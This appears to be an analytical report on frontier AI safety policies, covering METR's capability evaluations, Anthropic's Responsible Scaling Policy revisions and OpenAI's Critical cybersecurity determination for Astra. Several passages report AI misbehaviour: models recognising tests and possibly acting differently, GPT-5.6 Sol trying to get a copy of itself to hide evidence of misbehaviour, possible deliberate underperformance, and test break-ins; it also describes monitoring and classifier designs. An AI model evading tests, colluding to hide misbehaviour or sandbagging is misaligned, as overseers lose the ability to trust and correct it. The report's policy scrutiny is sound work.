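| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the suite's reliable range |

The top of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. METR doesn't consider any of the three estimates robust.

METR still judged that the model could not fully automate AI research and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. It relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, which suggested that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. This judgment was probably right, but the threshold is meant to catch a sudden departure from the trend, and the trend is a poor guide in that case.

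METR introduced longer and more open-ended tasks in November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks on the new suite that take a person about a working week, and the length of task that models can finish, called their time horizon, doubles every 3.6 months. At that rate, a suite whose longest tasks are four times a model's current horizon would last about seven months. Timing people on much longer tasks to find out how hard they are could take much of that time.

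High scores may also exaggerate what models can do. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that METR's original tasks were unrealistic because a computer could score all of them and none involved working with other agents. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the benchmark trend with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally, and finds that models manage much shorter tasks in real research. METR's newer results partly support these criticisms. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when models had to design new AI evaluations, METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. A developer whose threshold refers to replacing its top researchers therefore can't tell from a time horizon alone, however long, whether a model has crossed that threshold.

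### Hidden ability

Other problems with testing make a model look weaker or safer than it is, which is especially dangerous when a developer is trying to rule out a risk. The simplest is under-elicitation, where testers fail to get a model's best performance. Zhang and colleagues found that language models working alone often beat the novices they were helping, so the novices were not getting the best available help. A low score from such users is weak evidence of what a more skilled user could do.

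*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) also reports that frontier models can often recognise when they are being tested, and introduces a tool to measure how recognisable a particular benchmark is. In its draft share prospectus, Anthropic describes this possibility as a "significant limitation" on judging whether its models are safe, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*.

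A model's ability to recognize a test matters only if the model then behaves differently, and the evidence on that is mixed. In *SayDo* (2026), models controlled simulated robots during hazardous tasks. One open model acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where its written reasoning showed that it suspected a test, and in 39% of the rest. If it suspected a test in a fifth of episodes, testers would measure a rate of 36%, close to the 39% they would want to know about. If it suspected a test every time, they would measure 24% and could be badly misled. However, *SayDo* found that suspecting a test had no systematic effect on outcomes. In one episode, a model guessed that it was in a test where the right answer might be to refuse, and went ahead anyway.

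Awareness may also come in several kinds. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) covers 37 open models and argues that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind the testers measured.

Most of this work concerns how a model chooses to act, but a capability threshold depends on what it can do. The equivalent problem for a threshold would be a model that recognises a test and deliberately does badly. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its test environment, and OpenAI told METR of incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour. METR found it reassuring that such behaviour was easy to catch. METR would worry more about a future model that misbehaved much less, because that model might have learned to avoid detection.

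### Would a sceptic reach the same verdict?

Somebody has to decide from this evidence whether a line has been crossed, and at the developers that person is usually an insider. A forum post on the state of these policies in late 2024 included a thought experiment called the LeCun test, named after Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who has long dismissed warnings of catastrophe. In the test, another developer adopts a copy of the policy as binding and puts someone in charge of it who thinks the safety concerns are mostly nonsense. If the policy is well written, the developer should still behave safely, or at least fail in a way that everyone can see. The post concluded that nobody knew how to write a policy that would pass, unless it was extremely conservative.

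The wet-lab trial shows why. Fewer people finished with language models than without them, so a sceptic could conclude that the models don't significantly help. A worried official could cite the estimate of 1.4 times and the 21 intermediate steps, and conclude that they might. Both would be reporting the results accurately, and the phrase "significantly help" doesn't settle which of them is right.

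To bind the sceptic, the policy would have to specify the study, the number of participants, what effect size counts and what happens if the result is unclear. That detail would make the policy harder to evade but also more likely to go out of date. Someone writing it in 2023 might well have chosen a written test that every frontier model would soon pass.

Making failures visible should be easier, because it requires only that the developer publish its evidence and that someone competent check it. Painter wanted much more peer review of this kind in 2025. He feared that companies would publish long evaluations that no outside expert would read closely enough to tell whether the tests were good proxies for the thresholds.

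### What outside evaluators could check

METR has since done some of this checking. It accepts no payment from AI companies, though they give it free access to their models, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

OpenAI gave METR a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without the usual restrictions and let METR read the model's unedited reasoning. In return, METR signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result. But OpenAI could legally have stopped it from publishing conclusions based on private information, so METR warns that its work "shouldn't be interpreted as robust formal oversight".

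METR (2026) was more critical in May, when it reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February Risk Report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, and METR criticised the sample size, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic had framed them. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. Much of the other evidence was private. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR needed a draft of Anthropic's internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions to do its review. Ordinary readers of the Risk Report would not have had access to either.

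In the most thorough outside check, METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff, and published its findings on 5 November. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the earlier rate, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). On Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, the estimate was 1.9 times, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

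Anthropic's threshold for automated research requires a doubling, which is inside that interval. On these figures, the true rate is roughly as likely to be above two as below it. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (recursive self-improvement), Rodriguez adds that Anthropic's August report put the speed-up at "less than a factor of 2", and that METR got 1.97 from the company's private numbers. The company's statement was accurate, but the difference of 0.03 is far smaller than the measurement error. METR also cautioned that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent speed-up look larger.

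People with only public information could easily have reached a different answer. Mowshowitz accepts in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at released models could argue that progress had jumped once and otherwise kept its old pace. That argument fails once the unreleased models are included. The philosopher Toby Ord raised a related objection, which Rodriguez calls the strongest she has seen. Ord's point is that one model, Mythos, came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump. Allowing for that jump reduces the speed-up to about 1.4 times.

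The researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that the benchmark scores were never METR's main evidence, only the part that Anthropic had not redacted. The public can't settle that dispute, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful. METR acknowledges that readers have to trust its judgement more than they should. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but defended them because the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. This concern is reasonable and would apply to almost any threshold for automated research, since the best evidence of a speed-up is often an account of how it happened.

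METR did establish that Anthropic's public report "overall understates" the acceleration, which outsiders could not have found alone. In its formal review of the mid-July models, METR had gone no further than calling it "plausible" that the threshold had been crossed. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, was firmer in November, writing as her personal opinion that the line seemed to have been crossed already. Within days, Anthropic decided that it had met the threshold.

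### "Cannot rule out" as a trigger

A developer can avoid much of this difficulty by applying the safeguards as soon as it cannot show that a model is below the line, as Anthropic did in May 2025. Under this rule, the wet-lab trial would clearly trigger the safeguards, because its interval includes a doubling of novices' success. The rule also gives developers a reason to pay for good tests, because a developer with poor ones will face restrictions sooner.

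But the effective line is then wherever the tests stop working, which may be long before the danger begins. Suppose danger begins when a model can complete tasks that take a person 160 hours, and the tests are reliable only up to 20 hours. The horizon has to double three times to go from 20 hours to 160, which takes about eleven months at the pace METR measured in November. The safeguards would arrive about eleven months early, and nobody would have chosen that margin, because it would depend on how much someone had spent on writing harder tasks.

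Whether that is acceptable depends on the response. Eleven months of extra classifiers might annoy some of a developer's customers, while an eleven-month halt could make the developer lose its position in the industry. If OpenAI had applied this rule to its Critical threshold for self-improvement, using only METR's time horizons, it would probably have had to halt development over GPT-5.6 Sol. METR, which also looked at other evidence, did not believe the model met the threshold.

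The rule doesn't remove judgement either, because someone must still decide what counts as ruling a capability out. Anthropic thought its evidence on automated research was good enough in February 2026, and METR disagreed. A sceptic in charge of the policy could accept much weaker evidence and claim to have followed the text. A policy could limit this by stating the confidence required, such as a chance of no more than 5% that the model is over the line, but people would still argue about how to estimate that chance.

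Painter thought developers should prepare for the point when they can no longer argue that a model lacks a dangerous capability. They would then have to assume that the model has the capability and show that their monitoring and other controls would contain it. He worried that this work would move too slowly, and that companies with dangerous models would keep making "half-spirited efforts at justifying their inability".

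## What happened when Anthropic's models approached its lines?

Anthropic's policy has the longest record of any frontier safety framework, and the company has revised it eight times since September 2023. In its changelog, Anthropic gives reasons for most of the changes. The table covers the changes that moved a line or altered what a line required. "Looser" means Anthropic has to do less than before, or do it later.

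| Version | Change | Direction | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Stops self-replication from triggering ASL-3 automatically | Looser | At the level first considered, the ability would not call for ASL-3 |
| 2.0, October 2024 | Adds a line for AI that can significantly advance AI development | Stricter | Progress could outpace the company's ability to assess risk |
| 2.0, October 2024 | Replaces fixed tests with a case that the model is well below the line | Looser on method, stricter on proof | Fixed tests may miss new risks or be too cautious |
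| 2.1, March 2025 | Adds a line for help to state weapons programmes; splits the research line in two | Stricter | To clarify which abilities need more than ASL-3 |
| 2.1, March 2025 | Ends the promise to define the next level's tests in advance | Looser | Capabilities do not come in neat levels |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Removes sophisticated insiders from the attackers ASL-3 security must stop | Looser | A jailbreak is a likelier route to mass misuse than theft |
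| 3.0, February 2026 | Drops the junior-researcher line and the general promise to pause | Looser | A lone pause could leave the least careful developers in front |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Adds a sabotage line | Stricter | Models used inside AI companies could tamper with their successors |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Defines the research line by overall progress, excluding researchers' productivity | Clarified | Readers had pointed out that the old wording was unclear |
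| 3.3, May 2026 | Redraws the novel-weapons line | Mixed | To match the threat better |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Excludes steady or slowing progress from the research line | Looser | The line should catch the start of self-reinforcing improvement |

Version 3.2, in April 2026, changed the oversight of Risk Reports and moved no line.

### The first line to move

In version 1.0, Anthropic limited its commitments to catastrophic risks. It defined these as large-scale devastation, such as thousands of deaths, that an AI model directly causes and that would not have happened without it. Autonomous replication and adaptation was one of the abilities that triggered ASL-3. A model with this ability might earn money and use it to run copies of itself that people would struggle to shut down.

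Thirteen months later, Anthropic turned that trigger into a checkpoint. Reaching it would lead to more testing and faster work on safeguards, but would no longer automatically require ASL-3. Anthropic said it had originally wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats.

This is the clearest example in the policy's history of a misplaced trigger. But Anthropic also had another reason to move it. Its teams were still building ASL-3 safeguards when it released version 2.0, so it might have had to hold back a model that crossed the old line that autumn until the safeguards were ready.

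Anthropic also had trouble with its detailed testing rules. The first policy required tests every three months and a safety margin equal to a sixfold increase in effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with better algorithms. Looking back on its first year, Anthropic reported four lapses:

- It finished one round of tests three days late.
- It changed its autonomy tests without updating the policy, which one reading of the rules required.
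- It left some basic techniques for drawing out a model's best performance out of certain tests.
- It did not design the tests in one area to establish the sixfold margin, because its methods could not predict a margin that precisely.

Anthropic judged that none of this had created more than minimal risk, and concluded that it needed more flexibility and better tracking of its own compliance. The late tests support the case for flexibility, since the teams had used the three days to improve them. The missing techniques are more worrying, because weak testing can make a dangerous model look safe.

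The second version of the policy gave Anthropic more freedom over how to test a model, but also required it to make a positive case that the model was far enough from each threshold. By March 2025, the policy clearly required Anthropic to act as though a model had crossed a threshold if it could not make that case.

### Activating ASL-3 without a finding

When version 2.2 took effect on 14 May 2025, all of Anthropic's models were still under ASL-2. The company activated ASL-3 later that month because of a line then called CBRN-3.

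CBRN-3 covered significant help for people with basic technical backgrounds who wanted to make or obtain weapons and use them. Anthropic said in an appendix that it would measure this help by comparing what attackers could achieve with full access to the model and what they could achieve with the online resources of 2023. It would assume that they had funding and up to a year, but no initial specialist expertise.

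To stay under ASL-2, Anthropic had to show that it had identified the most important ways an attacker might use the model, and run tests that gave strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills. Its researchers also had to try hard to get useful results from a version without safety training, since an attacker might jailbreak or steal the model. Finally, they had to forecast how much the results might improve before the next round of tests.

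Anthropic decided that it could no longer make this case in biology, though it also had no strong argument that the risk was high. It activated ASL-3 because its policy put the burden of proof on the claim of safety.

The rule worked as intended. In a footnote to version 2.2, Anthropic had anticipated this situation, warning of a possible "substantial period" in which a model was not demonstrably close to a threshold but the company still could not rule out the risk.

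### What the safeguards had to do

The ASL-3 standard for released models set a goal but did not prescribe methods. Anthropic had to show that attackers with realistic resources were "highly unlikely" to get consistent help that greatly increased their ability to cause a catastrophe. It also had to find and fix successful attacks before they added much to the danger.

In October 2024, Anthropic had described a four-layer design. Access controls would let the company adjust its safeguards for customers it had vetted. Classifiers would check requests and answers in real time, updating their assessment of an answer as the model wrote it. A slower system would then look for anything they missed, perhaps using a cheap model to scan conversations and a stronger one to examine the suspicious ones. Finally, staff would look for new jailbreaks and retrain the classifiers to catch them.

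The security standard covered attacks by criminals, terrorist groups, corporate spies, most insiders without access to the weights, and state hackers using broad, untargeted methods. It did not cover state programmes that specifically targeted Anthropic, or the ten or so non-state groups with comparable resources. Anthropic expected to need 5–10% of its employees working on security or related tasks.

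If the safeguards had not been ready, Anthropic could have used temporary measures that gave the same assurance. If those had also failed, it would have had to withdraw the model or, for a security failure, delete its weights. It would also have had to pause training on any model at least as capable until it met the security standard.

None of this proved necessary. Anthropic says it put ASL-3 in place at "reasonable costs" to the company. That makes ASL-3 a success for an early line, but a weak test of whether Anthropic would make a large sacrifice to keep one.

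Anthropic and Karnofsky both say the policy led to the classifiers that block dangerous help in biology and chemistry. Anthropic adds that some other companies have since introduced similar classifiers. Both helped to write the policy they are judging, and other companies might have built classifiers anyway as their models improved. But Karnofsky's account of how many departments had to cooperate makes it plausible that Anthropic's classifiers would have been weaker or come later without a published requirement.

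### A security standard with two meanings

The record on security is less impressive, partly because people inside Anthropic disagreed about the goal. According to Karnofsky, some thought ASL-3 meant that even a skilled employee with authorised access to the model weights should be unable to steal them, which he considers unrealistic in the time available. Others thought the standard didn't cover sophisticated insiders. He believes Anthropic could probably have met that lower standard without limiting how fast data can leave its network, a measure on which it had spent a lot of effort.

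Anthropic settled the question in favour of the lower standard in version 2.2, less than three weeks before it activated that standard. Until then, the policy had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new version excluded anyone working for a state, as well as every insider who had, or could request, access to systems that process the weights.

Anthropic argued that CBRN-3 concerned the harm from large numbers of people gaining the use of an unguarded model, and that they are more likely to gain it through a jailbreak that works on every question than through theft by one of a few employees. This is a reasonable argument about placement, and Anthropic could have made it in 2023. It instead made the argument just before the standard took effect, which suggests that having to comply made it look more closely at what it had promised, or made it less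 willing to do the work, or both.

### The lines above ASL-3

In March 2025, Anthropic added CBRN-4 to the policy to cover substantial help for a moderately resourced state weapons programme. Anthropic defined such help as raising a team with the skills of newly qualified PhD biologists to roughly the level of a world-class, state-backed bioweapons team. The highest research line, AI R&D-5, covered a dramatic acceleration of AI progress.

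A model that crossed AI R&D-5 would need at least ASL-4 security, which meant protecting its weights from theft by state-level attackers. Anthropic expected CBRN-4 to require ASL-4 security too, along with stronger but not yet specified protections for released models. Anthropic still said it believed the safeguards in its table were "achievable with sufficient investment and advance planning".

By February 2026, Karnofsky saw no way to provide the safeguards in time without something like a long pause, and Anthropic was saying that it might not be able to provide them alone. Its confidence in March 2025 is hard to justify, because it had not yet decided what some of the safeguards would be.

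The same revision ended what remained of the 2023 promise to define each level before building models at the level below. Anthropic instead promised to reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it moved to stronger safeguards. It reasoned that dangerous abilities don't arrive in the neat groups that numbered levels imply. That was probably true, but the old promise would have become relevant within two months, when ASL-3 took effect.

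Anthropic says it considered keeping the higher levels, ASL-4 and ASL-5, and making them easy to meet, but rejected the idea because it would undermine the policy's intended spirit.

### From one junior researcher to two years in one

No line has changed more often than the one for automated AI research. Version 1.0 had only the self-replication trigger. Version 2.0 added a threshold for models that could significantly advance AI development, and version 2.1 split it into AI R&D-4 and AI R&D-5.

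A model would reach AI R&D-4 if it could "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher" at Anthropic. The requirements were much milder than for AI R&D-5. Anthropic would need ASL-3 security and a written case that it had reduced the risks from models pursuing the wrong goals to acceptable levels. The security requirement was odd because, according to the same document's changelog, the dangers at this level came from models sabotaging the company from within and generally did not depend on stolen weights.

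As a shortcut, Anthropic considered both research lines uncrossed as long as a model could not do a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. This test was of little use by February 2026, when METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 could complete tasks that take an expert twelve hours.

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Opus 4.6 did not cross the AI R&D-4 threshold. But it repeated a warning from the system cards (safety reports) for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 that confidently ruling out the threshold was becoming "increasingly difficult" and depended on judgements more subjective than the company would like. Anthropic had therefore promised a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, and it published the one for Opus 4.6 that day.

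Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy removed AI R&D-4. A wish to avoid burdensome requirements does not explain the removal very well, because ASL-3 security was already in place and Anthropic was already writing reports on sabotage. The new policy's sabotage line also covers much of the same danger, and its trigger depends on how much access and trust people give a model. That seems a better guide to the risk of sabotage than whether the model could replace a junior employee. But the new policy only requires Anthropic to describe the risk, whereas the old one required it to argue that the risk was acceptable.

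Version 3.0 kept a single research line, for a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one. Anthropic took this from AI R&D-5, for which it had worked out a number. Anthropic estimated that between 2018 and 2024 the computing power used to train frontier models had grown 4.2-fold a year. Better algorithms were worth another factor of 2.8, and improvements made after the main training run a further factor of 3. Together these gave

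4.2 × 2.8 × 3 ≈ 35-fold a year.

Fitting two such years of progress into one would mean a gain of 35 × 35, or 1,225-fold, which Anthropic rounded to about 1,000. The factor of 3 was an informal estimate, and squaring the total magnifies any error in that estimate. If the true factor were 2, the line would be at about 550-fold, and if it were 4, at about 2,200-fold. The current policy's example of an 81-fold gain is much lower mainly because it leaves out improvements made after training.

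The 2025 test also had a flaw that later versions corrected. It applied to the world's most capable model, regardless of why progress had sped up. A rival could have triggered it by building an enormous data centre, without any help from AI researchers.

Version 3.0 introduced a new ambiguity, because "progress" could mean either the output of Anthropic's researchers or the improvement in its models. In version 3.1, Anthropic specified the improvement in models, which is harder to double. The July revision narrowed the threshold again. In November, Anthropic determined that it had met the threshold, which it had tried to define four times in twenty months.

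### The two weapons lines in 2026

The rewrite also replaced CBRN-3 and CBRN-4 with separate lines for non-novel and novel chemical and biological weapons, which Anthropic's system cards call CB-1 and CB-2. In September 2026, the company held that its models had reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

CB-1 is close to the old CBRN-3, and its wording about people with basic technical backgrounds has hardly changed since March 2025. Reaching it obliges Anthropic to keep safeguards it already had, so the determination added little burden and the pressure Karnofsky described would have been weak.

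CB-2 is harder to interpret because Anthropic redrew it in May. The February version covered models that could significantly help threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert support, create weapons capable of damage far beyond that of COVID-19. Under the current version, a model must be able to replace one of the few leading specialists a team would otherwise have to recruit, but the weapons need only be capable of damage comparable to that of COVID-19.

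The change made the capability half of the test harder to meet and the harm half easier. A model that gave a well-funded team a great deal of help but left it still needing a specialist could meet the February wording on capability but not the May wording. A model that could replace the specialist, but only for a weapon about as harmful as COVID-19, would cross the May line but not the February one. The September verdict may therefore depend on the May change in wording.

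Anthropic had less reason to avoid CB-2 than to avoid the line it replaced, because a crossing no longer requires the company to achieve, by itself, security that can withstand state attackers. This makes it easier to believe that Anthropic moved the line to match the danger.

### What version 3.0 dropped, kept and added

The largest change was to the company's default. Under the old policy, Williams and Freund explain, Anthropic started from strong safeguards and could relax them if rivals did not have similar ones. Now it starts from weaker safeguards and strengthens them if rivals do so or if it has a clear lead. The two policies would give similar results if Anthropic always knew what its rivals were doing. But Anthropic admits that it often won't know, and in those cases the new policy favours weaker safeguards than the old one did.

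Anthropic had already been widening its exception for rivals. According to Williams and Freund, the 2023 policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency". They cite the policy's example of a clearly bad actor moving so recklessly that a global catastrophe was likely and imminent. The second version of the policy extended the exception to cover rivals without equivalent protections, and by 2026 the exception had become the normal case.

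Version 3.0 also specifies responses for fewer levels of future capability. It no longer covers radiological and nuclear weapons, omits the earlier commitment to keep studying cyber operations, and gives no reason for either change. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic may have come to think these risks were unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The omission of cyber operations looked worse five months later, when Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during tests.

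Anthropic kept its ASL-3 protections, the Responsible Scaling Officer, a channel for staff to report violations and a yearly outside review of whether it follows its own procedures. It added the Risk Reports and the Roadmap. It also promised to make "a significant effort" to match any significantly better safeguard that a competitor adopts, if it could do so at similar or lower cost, though it will not necessarily delay a model to do so.

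Williams and Freund think the end of the pause commitment makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Under the old rules, releasing a model without adequate safeguards would have brought public scrutiny and perhaps government action. They doubt that a report admitting high risk would have the same effect. They also fear that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the added transparency. They argue that a company that blames a collective problem should push harder for regulation. It could also still have made promises about what it controls, they argue, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals.

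On the other hand, Williams and Freund compare the new policy with the realistic alternatives. Anthropic could have kept the old commitment and paused, but it would have fallen behind. It could have kept the commitment and used the exception for rivals, but this would have encouraged it to claim that its own models added little to the danger. They prefer an open change with some compensating measures. They were also less troubled by the loss of the pause commitment because they had never thought Anthropic likely to pause.

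If the commitment was never credible, the public lost little when Anthropic dropped it, but it was also unlikely to force Anthropic into a harmful pause. That weakens both their case against the change and their case for it. The stronger argument for dropping the commitment is that, credible or not, it was already distorting the company's assessments of its own models.

### Wrong place or too high a price?

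Anthropic says it placed the self-replication trigger and the first testing rules badly, and it corrected them within thirteen months. The CBRN-3 threshold worked much better. It led the company to build useful safeguards before anyone could prove they were necessary, and its successor has nearly the same wording.

The research acceleration line failed in a different way. Its trigger, compressing two years of progress into one, was essentially the same in February 2026 as in March 2025. Anthropic changed the response, replacing ASL-4 security with monitoring, research projects and reports. If the trigger had been the main problem, Anthropic would have moved it. The company had instead decided that it could not achieve the required protection and that stopping would do too little good if other developers did not stop too.

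The timing of the changes supports a similar reading. Most of the stricter changes concerned abilities that no model yet had. Several of the looser ones came just before an obligation took effect, as with the insiders, or when the company could barely rule out that a model had crossed a threshold, as with AI R&D-4. This pattern doesn't prove bad faith, because people learn most about a rule when they are about to apply it. But if learning alone explained the changes, it should sometimes have shown that a rule was too weak. Anthropic did more than its policy required with the sabotage reports, as a model approached a line, but the revisions contain few other examples of this.

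Anthropic has since met its threshold for automated research. This is the first of its highest lines that Anthropic says it has reached. Under the 2025 policy, crossing the equivalent line would have required protection against state-level theft. By November 2026, that protection was only a recommendation to the industry, so the crossing does not show whether Anthropic would have stopped to provide it.

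## What happened when an OpenAI model reached the Critical line?

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Its Preparedness Framework still required it to halt further development at that threshold, as it had since April 2025. Anthropic, by contrast, had made the consequences of reaching its highest research threshold milder before meeting it. Astra is therefore the clearest case so far of a model reaching a developer's highest threshold.

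### What OpenAI had promised to do

The framework's first version, a December 2023 beta, set up a scorecard of current risks and an internal Safety Advisory Group. In an update for the Paris AI summit, OpenAI (2025) listed the risk categories as cybersecurity, CBRN weapons, persuasion and autonomy, along with "unknown unknowns".

Under the 2023 rule for Critical, OpenAI could develop a model further only if the risk remaining after safeguards was High or lower. OpenAI could therefore keep developing a model with Critical abilities if safeguards reduced the risk to that level.

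In the April 2025 version, OpenAI based the threshold on what the model can do and dropped its "flawed" method of re-running capability tests on a model with its safeguards switched on.

Under that version, OpenAI did have to "halt" development at Critical, but only until it had written a standard for Critical safeguards. Development could then continue under safeguards that worked. OpenAI set no minimum length for the halt and required no outside approval to end it. The company's leaders can decide without the Safety Advisory Group, though the board can reverse their decisions.

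OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. It didn't, so when Astra arrived the framework's examples of adequate safeguards still covered only the High level.

OpenAI's framework was also less strict than Anthropic's about uncertainty. Anthropic's policy had required the company to treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless it could show otherwise. OpenAI promised only to start work on safeguards when a model "appears likely" to cross a threshold, and to add protections during development if it forecast that a model would reach Critical.

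### The argument over GPT-5.3-Codex

The framework's wording first caused a dispute at the High level. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* reported that its models' scores on capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system, had risen from 27% in August 2025 to 76% in November. OpenAI began planning as though each new model could reach High. On 5 February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and treated it as High as a precaution.

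Within days, a watchdog group called the Midas Project claimed that the release broke OpenAI's own safety commitments. According to Fortune (Nolan, 2026), that could also have violated California's SB 53, which took effect in January. The law requires the AI developers it covers to follow their own safety commitments and forbids misleading statements about whether they do. An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune that the company was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53".

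OpenAI replied that the misalignment safeguards applied only "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. That phrase comes from a column describing the risk, where OpenAI explains that a model with both abilities might get around sandboxes (isolated environments for running models) and monitoring. The next column, which lists the required safeguards, has no such condition and calls for High-standard protection against misalignment in any "large-scale internal deployment". In a separate table, OpenAI lists a report on misalignment safeguards as its response when a model is High in any category.

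On the wording alone, the watchdog seems to have the better argument, but the two readings may differ little in practice. One way to meet the misalignment requirement is to show through tests that the model can't act autonomously. If OpenAI had good evidence of that, it could have satisfied the stricter reading by putting the evidence in a formal safeguards report. The main effect of its narrower reading is that it doesn't have to make that case. The requirement applies to large-scale use inside the company, so a public release wouldn't breach it unless OpenAI was also using the model widely itself.

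Because a law made a voluntary document binding, the dispute over whether OpenAI broke that law could depend on which column of a table contains a condition. The drafters may not have expected anyone to read the table that closely. OpenAI now covers its legal duties in the separate Frontier Governance Framework, so a similar dispute today would probably be about that document.

### From "cannot rule out" to release

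After several days of internal tests and expert assessments, OpenAI concluded on the night of 6 August that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra. It announced this the next day, and a limited release followed 27 days after the announcement.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI decided or disclosed | What it did about development or release |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | It cannot rule out Critical for Astra | Pauses Astra work that does not meet stricter security requirements |
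| 18 August | It will rewrite the Preparedness Framework | Discloses a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on models meant for deployment; keeps its largest planned run on hold |
| 28 August | New safety and security requirements are in place | Restarts the largest run |
| 1 September | Astra meets the Critical threshold | Says the safeguards are sufficient for release |
| 3 September | | Begins a limited release |

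Some of this was a response to the July break-in at Hugging Face, which a different model had carried out, rather than to the Critical line. In its September announcement, OpenAI says the two-week pause followed the break-in and gave it time to harden its training systems. The pause covered some of Astra's training, but it is weak evidence that the Critical line changed OpenAI's behaviour.

Astra's possible Critical rating also led to other restrictions. On 7 August, OpenAI introduced isolated test environments, tighter limits on network access and stronger protection for the model's weights. It also extended monitoring to every use of Astra with tools, not only during training and evaluation. According to OpenAI, a "significant number" of workloads had yet to meet the new security standard by 18 August.

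OpenAI's monitoring used detectors that inspected the model's internal activity as it produced each token, a small piece of text, and passed anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. If an alert indicated that a model might have crossed a critical security boundary, OpenAI expected staff to pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. The company estimated that the monitoring would need about 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored.

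### What the Critical threshold means

A model can reach Critical in cybersecurity in either of two ways. One is to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended systems. The table compares each phrase of this part of the definition with the evidence OpenAI published on 1 September.

| Phrase | What it seems to require | Evidence for Astra |
|---|---|---|
| "identify and develop" | The model finds the flaw and also builds the attack | It did both in a browser and an operating system |
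| "functional" | The attack works | The browser attack ran commands on the host computer |
| "zero-day exploits" | The software's maker doesn't know about the flaw | It used two such flaws in a benchmark, and found others in expert-led tests |
| "all severity levels" | The most serious flaws are included | An ordinary user account gained full control of the operating system |
| "many" | More than a few systems, with no number given | OpenAI describes attacks on a browser engine, a browser and an operating system |
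| "hardened real-world critical systems" | Important, well-defended systems that people actually use | OpenAI calls the browser and the operating system hardened |
| "without human intervention" | Nobody helps during the work | Experts led some of the tests; OpenAI doesn't say how much they helped |

The other way to reach the Critical line is to "devise and execute end-to-end novel strategies" for attacking hardened targets, given only a general goal. For example, a model might be told to get into a well-defended company's network and have to work out how on its own. OpenAI didn't specify which condition Astra had met, but its summary of the verdict closely matches the condition about unknown flaws.

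Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether models can build attacks from known flaws. This is OpenAI's most striking result but among its weaker evidence, because the model may have seen some of the answers in training and the test doesn't measure whether it can find unknown flaws. OpenAI therefore made a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public only between June and August. All were in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra succeeded much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, using far less text, and discovered two unknown flaws in the process. Those discoveries are better evidence than the perfect score, because the model can't have memorised flaws that nobody had reported.

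The published results give strong evidence about whether the attacks worked and how serious they were, but weaker evidence on the "many" and "without human intervention" parts of the Critical definition. OpenAI's summary says that Astra can work "without a person guiding each step", which would allow some human help. A company that wanted to deny that its model was Critical could have cited this weaker evidence.

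OpenAI didn't do that, but it also had less to lose by declaring Astra Critical than it would have had on 7 August. By September the safeguards were ready, and OpenAI declared the model Critical and fit for release in the same announcement.

### Was the line in a useful place?

The Critical line was probably in the right place for misuse by customers. Astra could build an attack that took over a computer when its browser opened a file, which would be valuable to criminals. OpenAI recognised the danger before giving customers access, and initially planned to limit the most advanced cyber work to a small group of testers. Although the definition was sixteen months old by then, OpenAI could still use it to reach a verdict in under a month.

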